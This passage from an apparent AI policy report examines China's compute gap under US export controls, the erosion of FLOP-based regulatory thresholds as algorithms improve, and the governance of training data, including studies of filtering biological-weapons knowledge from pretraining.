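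Chinese factories also lack the most advanced lithography machines. TSMC can fit about twice as many transistors into the same area as SMIC, China's leading contract manufacturer, and Epoch AI expects that advantage to last until at least 2030. Huawei tries to compensate by connecting more chips into each system, but it still can't meet demand at home. In September, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported that the company had put off selling its chips abroad.

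Satellite images suggest a similar gap. In November 2026, Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, examined Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, which is among the largest AI data centres in China. They counted the cooling units on its roofs to estimate how much heat these could remove, and therefore how much power the computers inside could use. They then used Huawei's sales figures to estimate which chips the site contained, and put its computing power at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much. Two other Chinese sites may be slightly larger than Horinger, but that would hardly change the comparison.

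Chinese developers use these chips mainly to run models they have already trained. In December 2026, DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 was handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, as TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* says that developers are beginning to train models on Chinese chips too. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible.

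Software is one obstacle to training on Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes their software as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. Developers who can't get them can still train on Chinese chips, at a higher cost.

Congress is considering the Match Act, which would tighten limits on advanced chipmaking equipment by pressing allies to restrict maintenance in China as well as sales to it. The Dutch government objected to the bill on ASML's behalf. Restricting maintenance could matter more in the short run because Chinese factories already own many of the older machines.

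### What have the controls achieved?

Chinese models are much closer to the American frontier than China's supply of chips would suggest. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match scores that proprietary models had already reached. On 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. In September, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) had put the usual gap at about four months. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a wider gap in cybersecurity, of six to seven months.

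The gap in computing power is far larger, though its size depends on what one counts. According to Epoch AI's summary of the geopolitics of AI, customs records suggest that about 10% of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 ended up in China and 72% in the United States. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* finds that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's figure for China of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, which includes smuggled and rented chips, is about 14% of the world total.

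We can't conclude from the three-month lag that the controls have failed, or from the gap in computing power that they have worked, because neither figure shows what would have happened without them.

The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind closed models on the same date, almost twice as far as Kimi, although no export control keeps Amazon from buying chips. The lag between open-weight and closed models therefore depends partly on who chooses to publish their best weights, and also on the tests used. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so comparing all models on one fixed set is a mistake. Test scores also don't measure how many people a company can serve or how many experiments it can run, which is where a shortage of chips should hurt most.

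A lag in time is also only an indirect measure of a shortage of computing power. The effective compute of leading developers grows 10- to 30-fold a year, so it roughly doubles in 93 days. If compute alone determined ability, Kimi's developer would need about half the effective training compute of the American leaders. A Chinese company could reach that level by concentrating its chips on one model, even if China as a whole had far less compute than the United States. Followers can also learn from published research, use more efficient algorithms and train on stronger models' outputs.

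The controls explain only part of the difference in computing power. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI, so they would probably have bought fewer chips even without the controls. But the chip shortage may also have reduced their earnings. Beijing's restrictions have also kept out chips that Washington was willing to license.

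Prices are a better guide to the effect of the controls, as they were in the studies of drug precursors. Epoch AI says smuggled chips can sell in China for one and a half to two times the server maker's price. In two reported deals, servers originally worth $50 million sold for $103 million, and servers originally worth $180 million sold for $230 million. Buyers would not pay such premiums if they could easily get the same chips legally. But many companies have avoided this premium by renting chips instead. If the November rule blocks renting, smuggling should become more profitable, as it seems to have done when Washington restricted the H20 in 2025. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of chips entered China illegally in the following three months.

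Legal sales could matter more than all of these workarounds. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that three million H200s sold in 2026 would have given China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. That is a reasonable measure of what a complete ban can withhold, though the United States no longer completely bans sales of these chips to China.

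## Does a limit on training compute hold when algorithms improve?

Export controls limit the chips a rival can buy. Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI already have their chips, so legislators who want to oversee them use training compute, the number of FLOP used to train each model. The EU and three American states attach duties to models above a certain total. These thresholds determine which developers must answer to a regulator, but don't forbid anyone to train or release a model. They still identify those developers reasonably well. They work much less well as a permanent measure of which models are dangerously capable, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute every year.

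### What the thresholds trigger

Ideally, a government would regulate a model based on what it can do. But developers often discover a model's capabilities only after training or even releasing it, as Belfield (2024) explains in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. By then someone may have stolen the model. A FLOP total is a rough substitute for capabilities that a developer can estimate before training starts. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* adds that officials can verify the total afterwards, and that a high threshold exempts universities and small companies, which can't afford such large training runs.

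The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains the two compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Its developer must document how it works, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Commission presumes that the model is as capable as the most advanced ones and poses "systemic risk". The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce any serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A developer can argue that a model above this threshold is harmless, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model below it as a systemic risk. The Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

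California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Every developer above it must publish basic facts about each model and report critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the laws define as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The table draws on AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

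| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | Deadline for reporting incidents | Distinctive feature | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^23 and 10^25 | "Without undue delay" | Commission can designate smaller models | August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | 15 days | Yearly official review of the definitions | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | 72 hours | Large developers register every two years | January 2027 |
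| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | 72 hours | Yearly independent audit of large developers from 2028 | January 2027 |

The tenfold difference between the European and American thresholds greatly affects how many models each one covers. Only a handful of models exceed the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP today, though analysts project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold within months.

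### How fast a fixed threshold erodes

Suppose a capability takes C FLOP to reach today, and the compute it needs halves every *d* months. After *t* months it needs only:

C × 2^(−t/d)

A threshold meant to catch that capability has to fall at the same rate. The 10^26 figure first became American policy in October 2023, in President Biden's since-revoked executive order on AI. With a halving time of eight months, catching the same capability 36 months later would take a threshold of:

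10^26 × 2^(−36/8) = 10^26 × 2^(−4.5) ≈ 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP

That is less than half the EU's threshold. A developer who stays just under 10^26 FLOP today can build a model that would have taken about 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP with 2023 algorithms.

The eight-month figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They collected more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on how well language models predicted standard texts, and estimated how much of the improvement came from better algorithms and how much from more compute. Their 95% confidence interval was about 5 to 14 months.

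| Halving time | Threshold needed after 36 months | Reduction from 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 6.8 × 10^23 | 147-fold |
| 8 months | 4.4 × 10^24 | 23-fold |
| 14 months | 1.7 × 10^25 | 6-fold |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about 25, so legislators who wanted a law to account for the erosion would have trouble choosing a rate. Even at the slowest rate, a threshold left unrevised for three years would miss most of what it was meant to catch.

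Newer estimates mostly point to faster progress. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, which would halve the compute needed for a given level of performance every six months. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and another group of colleagues used benchmark scores instead of text prediction and found rates higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them.

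A 2025 study, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, complicates all of these averages. Hans Gundlach of MIT and colleagues tried to find out which inventions had produced the gains. Earlier work implied that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The main inventions accounted for less than a tenfold gain when the researchers tested them on small models, and the researchers estimated that others described in the literature added less than another tenfold. Most of the remaining gain came from replacing an older network design, the LSTM, with the transformer, whose advantage grows as models get larger.

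If this is right, there is no single halving time. A gain of less than 100-fold over 11 years means that the compute needed by small models halved no faster than once every 20 months. The compute needed by large models fell much faster, and the legal thresholds apply to large models, so regulators can't rely on the slower figure. It does suggest that a hobbyist or a small criminal group gains less from new algorithms than the averages imply. Forecasts also become less certain, because the gain from switching to the transformer happened only once and nobody knows when another invention will have as large an effect.

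### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

The best-known evidence that frontier AI was getting cheaper came from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In December 2024, DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. Many commentators compared this with the hundreds of millions or billions of dollars that American companies were spending.

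The comparison was unfair, as DeepSeek's own report made fairly clear. The figure covered only the final training run. It left out earlier research and test runs on designs, algorithms and data, as well as salaries and the cost of buying the chips. DeepSeek later put the cost of turning V3 into its reasoning model, R1, at $294,000, not including the cost of V3 itself. Amodei also objected that American companies weren't spending billions on a single model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's leading model at the time, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

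The omissions make the dollar figure a poor guide to what it would take to start a company like DeepSeek, but they hardly affect the FLOP count, because most of the omitted items don't count toward a compute threshold either. V3 activates about 37 billion weights for each token (a word or part of a word), and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb multiplies the two figures together and then by six, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is well below the EU's higher threshold and about a thirtieth of the American one.

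Belfield puts the training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at 2 × 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek's V3 appeared 21 months later, did better on most tests and used about a sixth of the compute. A sixfold reduction in 21 months is a halving every eight months, almost exactly the rate that Ho and colleagues had estimated. This comparison covers only one pair of models, but it suggests that DeepSeek was roughly on trend, and that the trend alone was enough to bring a model better than GPT-4 below the threshold that GPT-4 had exceeded.

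### Who benefits from better algorithms?

Cheaper training helps leading developers as well as followers. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish two effects. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given level of ability. The performance effect is that every developer, including the richest, gets a better model from the same budget.

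If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, developers get about 23 times as much from the same compute after three years. A developer with 10^24 FLOP can then match what took 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP at the start, which may include abilities that worried regulators at the time. But a developer with 10^26 FLOP gains by the same factor, and still has 100 times as much compute. Pilz and colleagues conclude that the biggest spenders will usually discover new capabilities first, and that other developers will reach them later.

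If dangerous abilities appear first in the largest models, a regulator who watches only those models will get early warning and some time to prepare defences. But a compute threshold can't stop those abilities from later spreading to developers below it. How useful the warning is depends on the delay, which is now only three to seven months for the best open-weight models, depending on the test.

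Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, go further, and argue that the leaders' advantage will eventually almost disappear. They start from a standard formula for how a model's prediction error, or loss, falls as compute (C) grows:

Loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

A model's loss can't go below 1.7 however much compute a developer adds, because human text is never fully predictable. Gundlach and colleagues compare a developer who always spends $1,000 with a leader whose spending grows about 3.6-fold a year. Hardware improves 1.4-fold a year for both, and algorithms 2.8-fold. The leader pulls away at first. As its loss nears 1.7, each further multiplication of compute reduces the loss less, while the small developer still has a lot of easy improvement left. In their model, $1,000 was enough to train one of the best AI systems in 2017, and the gap is widest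 about three years later. It should have shrunk to about half its peak by 2026.

In at least one case, training costs have fallen more slowly than *Meek Models* assumes. In January 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reported that he could train a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-2 for about $73, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year. The paper's assumptions about hardware and algorithms imply a fall of 3.9-fold a year, or about 14,000-fold over the same period. One small model isn't conclusive evidence, but a slower fall is what one would expect if small models gain less from new algorithms, as Gundlach's later study found.

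The open-weight models close behind the leaders in 2026 don't support the strong form of the theory either. Their developers aren't meek, because staying that close probably still takes a great deal of compute. These models show that well-funded followers can keep up, but they are little evidence of what a developer with $1,000 could do.

The theory holds up better for people who want to run a model than for those who want to train one. Gundlach and colleagues compared the best models overall with the best ones available for $0.50 to $1 per million tokens (short pieces of text). The gap on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, shrank quickly. When they fixed model size instead of price, as a rough stand-in for a fixed training budget, the gap seemed to be constant or growing. Cheap models are often cheap because a rich developer trained them, so a small user's access depends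 on what larger companies choose to sell or publish.

A small difference in loss can also mean a large difference in what models can do. Gundlach and colleagues show that large developers keep their advantage for longer on tasks that require several correct steps. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish a 50-step task without a mistake about 36% of the time, compared with about 8% for a model that gets each step right 95% of the time. Coding agents take on much longer tasks than this, though they can often notice and fix their mistakes. Gundlach and colleagues are also unsure whether convergence will continue once models learn from reinforcement learning and synthetic data, since neither is necessarily limited to what human text can teach. This is a serious limitation because both had become central to training frontier models by 2026.

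### What the FLOP count misses

When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training took 90% to 99% of a model's training compute, according to an article by Epoch AI and members of Google DeepMind's policy staff. Total training compute was a fair guide to a model's ability at the time. Since then, developers have put much more effort into reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason through a problem before answering.

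All four laws count compute used for reinforcement learning, but they count every FLOP equally, and some FLOPs improve a model far more than others. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model probably built on it. The score on a test of graduate-level science questions rose from 48% to 77%, and on hard mathematics problems from 50% to 95%. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. Epoch AI thinks that using the same amount for more pre-training would have made almost no difference. Some of the gain came from letting o1 reason for longer rather than from the extra training.

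Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that this shift threatens any law that relies on the scale of pre-training. It could bring many more companies to the frontier by routes that regulators aren't watching. But there is also reason to expect FLOP totals to regain some of their meaning. Epoch AI reported that the compute used for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months. If it starts at a tenth of pre-training compute, one tenfold increase makes the two equal. Any further growth then raises the total substantially, and only the richest developers can pay for it.

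Compute used at inference is harder to deal with because no training total includes it. In one theory that Gundlach and colleagues discuss, the two kinds of compute are interchangeable, so halving training compute and doubling inference compute leaves performance unchanged. A developer could then stop training at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half the American threshold, and match a model trained with 10^26 by using twice as much compute on each answer. In practice the exchange has limits, since a weak model won't solve a hard problem however long it runs. Even so, the same model can be fairly harmless at its normal setting and much more capable for a customer who pays $1,000 for one answer, and the developer reports only one FLOP total for both cases.

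Tools cause a similar problem. Anthropic made its Claude models much better at programming by giving them access to files, databases and other software through Claude Code. Connecting a model to tools can require no additional training.

Developers also use compute to prepare for training, and the laws treat this inconsistently. The EU counts compute used to generate synthetic data, as PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* confirms. The American laws mention the original training run and later modifications, but not synthetic data. Generating synthetic data for Microsoft's small phi-4 model took about 25% as much compute as pre-training. Epoch AI also points to reward models, which grade another model's answers during reinforcement learning. OpenAI researchers partly credited theirs for a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad,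 but the rules generally ignore the compute used to build them.

A company that improves someone else's model may fall outside the rules. Under the European Commission's guidelines, it normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Going from GPT-4o to o1 probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's training compute, so another company could improve an open-weight model by a similar amount without taking on any of these duties. The one-third rule protects thousands of businesses that make minor adjustments, but it rests on the assumption that modifications using little compute change a model only slightly.

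### Could legislators repair the thresholds?

Officials can revise the threshold as algorithms improve, but whether they should raise or lower it depends on its purpose. To keep covering models with a particular capability, they should lower a threshold of 10^26 to about 4.4 × 10^24 after three years. To keep covering only the leading developers, whose training compute grows about fivefold a year, they should raise it to about 1.25 × 10^28 over the same period. A single threshold can't serve both purposes, because the two figures differ by a factor of almost 3,000.

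Most of the political pressure is to raise thresholds. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted the EU to raise its own to reduce the burden on their companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision, along with a way for developers to contest the result. In the findings at the start of SB 53, California's legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but that such companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in the future, and that the state might then need another law.

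Revision has also been slow. The AI Act requires the Commission to adjust its threshold when technology makes that necessary, which it can do without a new law. In July 2025 the Commission was preparing to brief governments on its plans. That October its research arm published studies of the question, as MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025) reported. In February 2026 a review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April the Commission still hadn't committed to a change. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, it fell by more than half between July 2025 and April 2026.

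California's procedure could be slower still. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, but only the legislature can adopt changes, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer without a vote, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Removing this power made the law more predictable and more democratic, but it left California with a process much like the one for drug precursors, in which officials identify a gap and then wait for legislators to act.

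Another possible fix is to count all the compute that contributes to a model. This would close some gaps, but it gives odd results with distillation. In an early example, the small "student" model kept 97% of its larger "teacher's" performance and took only 3% as much compute to train. If the law ignores the teacher's compute, a very capable student can fall far below the limit. If it adds the teacher's whole training run, every model that a company distils from its flagship counts as a frontier model, including ones small enough to run on a phone. A developer who distils a competitor's model may also not know how much compute the competitor used.

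As first signed, New York's RAISE Act included a sensible compromise. It covered a distilled model if its teacher was a frontier model and the distillation used more than $5 million of compute, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amended law drops that clause. Any broader count of compute also conflicts with California's goals for its definitions, which are that developers can tell in advance whether the law covers them, the calculation is simple, and outsiders can check it. Epoch AI adds that nobody yet knows how much each kind of compute contributes to ability, so even a complete total would be hard to interpret.

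The American laws also use revenue, which doesn't change when algorithms improve. New York first defined a large developer partly by whether it had spent more than $100 million on compute. It later switched to California's test of $500 million in annual revenue, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes. Revenue is easy to audit and identifies companies that can afford to comply. But a start-up can raise billions and train a frontier model before it sells anything. The old test would have covered such a company in full, but the new one imposes only the basic duties on it.

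More importantly, these laws apply their strictest rules only to developers that meet both tests, so the revenue test can only reduce the number of companies covered. A rich company whose efficient new model takes 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train has no duties for that model, however capable it is. For revenue to make up for the weakening compute threshold, legislators would have to apply the duties to developers that meet either test, which would bring in many large companies whose models are nowhere near the frontier.

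Of these four laws, only the AI Act lets officials reach a small developer with an unusually efficient model, because the Commission can designate models below the threshold. Before designating one, the Commission has to find out what the model can do, a task the FLOP count was supposed to make unnecessary.

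## Can training data be controlled?

A model below every compute threshold can still be dangerous if it is trained on certain data. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute in California and its partners trained on DNA, can predict the effects of mutations and generate new genetic sequences. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, its developers Brixi, Durrant and colleagues estimate that training the larger version took about 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a quarter of the EU's higher threshold. What Evo 2 can do with a virus depends heavily on which genomes it was trained on, and a FLOP count doesn't show which genomes those were.

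*Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) argues that rules about data would be more durable than rules about model size. This is plausible for small, specialised datasets that give a model a particular dangerous ability, but much less so for the general text that frontier models learn from, which is vast, mostly public and already held by many developers.

### General text and specialised data

A general training set contains at least hundreds of millions of documents, most of them from the web. No single document matters much, and a developer who loses access to one website can use others. Specialised collections can be far smaller. One that researchers often use as a harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons has 24,453 documents. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that the project that produced this collection, other datasets and test questions cost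 more than $200,000. New laboratory data are even harder to get, because someone has to run the experiments.

The eight questions for a control point therefore have very different answers for the two kinds of data. The table uses new laboratory data on dangerous viruses as the example of specialised data.

| Question | General text | New data on dangerous viruses |
|---|---|---|
| Can inspectors detect it? | Hardly, since copies are everywhere | Partly, through laboratories and funders |
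| Can its holder exclude people? | No, most of it is public | Yes, until someone publishes it |
| Can inspectors measure it? | Yes, but volume says little about risk | Yes, if the categories are clear |
| Are there few suppliers? | No | Fairly few |
| Is it necessary? | Yes in bulk, but no one part of it is | Probably, for some abilities |
| What can replace it? | Other text, or synthetic data | New experiments, or perhaps other biological data |
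| How much of its use is lawful? | Nearly all | Nearly all |
| How fast can users adapt? | Quickly | Slowly, if they need a laboratory |

The answers in the two columns match only on lawful use. Scientists use virus data to make vaccines and track outbreaks, so even a narrow restriction mostly affects legitimate work. The advantages in the right-hand column also disappear once someone publishes the data.

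Controlling general text would do almost nothing to help a government hold back a rival state, because the rival's developers already have it. Controls on specialised data are more promising against small groups, which may be able to download a capable model but can't easily produce the data it lacks.

### Proposals for governing data

*Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) makes the broader case for controlling frontier AI through its data. Data shape what a model can do, and a government could place duties on the organisations that produce, compile or sell them, or on the developers that train on them. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that data are easy to copy and increasingly easy to synthesise, and they make five main proposals meant to work around these problems.

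The first would help producers find out who has used their data. They would plant canary tokens in their datasets, which are strings of characters that appear nowhere else. If a finished model can reproduce the string, its developer probably trained on that dataset. Like the records that let police trace a seized drum of chemicals to its seller, canary tokens produce evidence only after the data has been diverted. A developer who knows about the string can also delete it.

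Another proposal would require developers to filter harmful material out of their training sets. Developers and data vendors would also have to report which datasets they use or sell, and in principle a regulator could compare the two sets of reports. Vendors would have to check who their customers are, too. These checks could work for companies that commission specialised data from experts, but the public web has no seller to carry them out.

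The fifth proposal is better security for datasets and for the programs that generate them. It is probably the least controversial, since companies already want to protect data they have paid for.

*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) suggests combining data rules with compute rules, because chips can reveal a large training run but not what the model is learning. An inspector who knows about the run could then ask for records of its data. But the combination is weakest where specialised data matter most, because adding specialised knowledge to an existing model can take so little compute that an inspector watching for large training runs won't notice it.

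### Laws that already reach training data

Governments have started to regulate training data, though mostly for reasons other than controlling frontier AI. China requires the data to come from lawful sources, according to *The Conscience Fallacy*. In July 2025 the European Commission published a template for the training summaries that the EU's AI Act requires. Developers use it to list their main datasets and the largest web domains they scraped, but not individual works.

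A list of domains can help a newspaper discover that a developer has scraped its site. It is much less useful for safety, because it might show that a developer used a large archive of scientific papers but not whether the developer first removed the few thousand papers that worried biosecurity experts.

Copyright law has affected developers' costs more, although nobody designed it to restrain AI. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training models on books was fair use but keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to destroy the pirated files and pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. That is about three times the computing bill for a frontier training run. But the settlement didn't require Anthropic to withdraw or retrain any model, and under the ruling a developer could still buy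 books, scan them and train on the scans.

Copyright is therefore a weak and poorly targeted way to slow frontier AI. It raises the price of data, which a leading developer can afford more easily than a start-up or a university. It also restricts documents based on who owns them, not how dangerous they are. For example, anyone may be free to train on virus research from an open-access journal, while Anthropic paid $3,000 for a pirated copy of a harmless novel.

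Copyright may even hinder safety rules. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that AI companies reveal little about their training data, partly for competitive reasons and partly because of copyright risks (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025). A detailed public report on a dataset could help regulators look for dangerous material, but it could also help authors identify companies to sue. Confidential reports to a regulator would reduce this conflict, but outsiders couldn't check them.

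### What happens when developers leave data out

A duty to filter training data makes sense only if removing dangerous material makes a model less dangerous without making it much less useful. Three projects have tested this by training models from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues, from the nonprofit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, removed text related to biological weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, did the same at Anthropic for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi.

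| | O'Brien and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Brixi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Text, 6.9 billion weights | Text, "medium" size | DNA, 7 and 40 billion weights |
| Dangerous knowledge | Fell to chance level on one of two main tests | Score fell from 33.7% to 30.8% (chance is 25%) | Predictions for human viruses useless |
| Other abilities | No loss found | No significant loss | Strong on human and bacterial DNA |
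| Later retraining | Resisted far longer than other safeguards did | Not tested | Restored some ability |

O'Brien and colleagues filtered their data in two stages. They first used a language model to extract a list of telltale terms from the 24,453 specialised documents. They kept any training document with fewer than two of these terms, so more than 90% needed no further checks. A small classifier, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, could then select which of the rest to keep. The whole process used less than 1% as much compute as training.

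They also trained a model with a cruder filter that skipped the classifier and removed every document containing two or more of the terms. This filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.4% in a final phase on higher-quality text. Using the classifier in the final phase reduced that share to 5%. Much of what the crude filter removed must have been ordinary biology, but the researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little.

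The usual test can overstate a model's knowledge, because each question has four possible answers and always picking the longest scores 46%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare them. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version. On the multiple-choice version they beat chance but still did worse than an unfiltered model. Their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading were about the same as the unfiltered model's.

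Resistance to retraining is the most important result for open-weight models, because anyone can alter them after downloading. Most safeguards are added late in a model's development, when the knowledge is already in its weights, so further training can bring that knowledge back. The filtered models resisted retraining more than ten times as long as models with the best of these late safeguards. Further training on harmless encyclopedia articles quickly undid the late safeguards but did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge. A company that adapts an open-weight model for customer service could therefore remove late safeguards by accident, but not the protection that comes from filtering.

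O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the filtered models did not withstand much retraining in absolute terms. Anyone who can retrain a model for a short time can usually afford to continue. The researchers think the bigger obstacle is getting good data for the retraining, which could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. If so, filtering works best when combined with limits on who can obtain the specialised data. But the experiments used a harmless substitute, and nobody knows how much effort it would take to assemble a dangerous dataset.

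The Anthropic result was much smaller. The unfiltered model scored only 8.7 percentage points above chance on the dangerous questions, and filtering reduced this to 5.8 points. Chen and colleagues correctly describe this as a one-third reduction, but the starting score was low. They found no significant loss on harmless chemistry and biology, the subjects that an overly broad filter would damage first. They left resistance to retraining for future work.

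Chen and colleagues compared six methods of filtering harmful documents out of training data. They had no labelled documents, so they tested the methods on harmful and harmless examples written by a model. A filter based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, scoring 0.96 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed documents and false alarms. It was too expensive to run on the whole training set, so they used a smaller model for the first pass and tried Sonnet as a second check. The model trained on data filtered this way scored slightly higher on dangerous questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect that real web pages differ too much from the invented examples. A company could therefore use a filter that had passed an official test and still produce a model just as capable of answering dangerous questions, so regulators would do better to test the trained model.

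Filtering also works for some kinds of content and not others. When other researchers removed toxic text from training sets, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to be rude or compliant from almost any text, whereas precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents. They also tried to improve on filtering by training models on false information about biological threats, but this didn't help and often raised the models' scores.

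These results don't show what would happen with a frontier model. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training as soon as the unfiltered model passed 50% on the standard test, and their models were weaker than others of the same size. A far more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the chemistry and biology that remained in its training data.

### Missing viruses in Evo 2

Evo 2's developers wanted to publish the model's weights, code and training data without giving everyone a tool for designing human viruses. After training, they tested whether the model could predict how mutations affect the proteins of viruses that infect people, and its predictions did not correlate with laboratory measurements. When they tried to make it generate such proteins, the output was effectively random. Yet it was among the best models at predicting which variants of BRCA1, a gene linked to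 breast cancer, are harmful.

Evo 2's developers warned that further training might get around the exclusion. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) report in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that several members of their team did this by retraining the model on viruses that infect humans. The model became better at predicting unseen sequences from such viruses, and at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. This is evidence that the missing data mattered. It also shows that filtering is limited when the data stay public, because someone else can train the model on what the developer left out.

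For now, developers decide for themselves what to exclude. OpenAI says it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the training data for its open-weight model, according to Fortune. Several other large developers have mentioned similar efforts, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had given precise details of what they removed or how well it worked. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, excluded viruses from the training data for its open version. *Protein Set Transformer* describes a model deliberately trained on viruses and judges the risk to be low, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in the data infect humans. That judgment may well be right, but each team is assessing the risk of its own model.

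### A proposal to grade biological data

Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026), in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, an article in *Science*, propose to replace these separate decisions with common rules. They would grade new biological data on five Biosecurity Data Levels, with stricter access at each step. Axios, in *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed the framework. The companion paper by Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues gives provisional definitions:

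| Level | Data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | Open |
| 1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed, with logs and download limits |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive and avoid detection | Users with verified identities |
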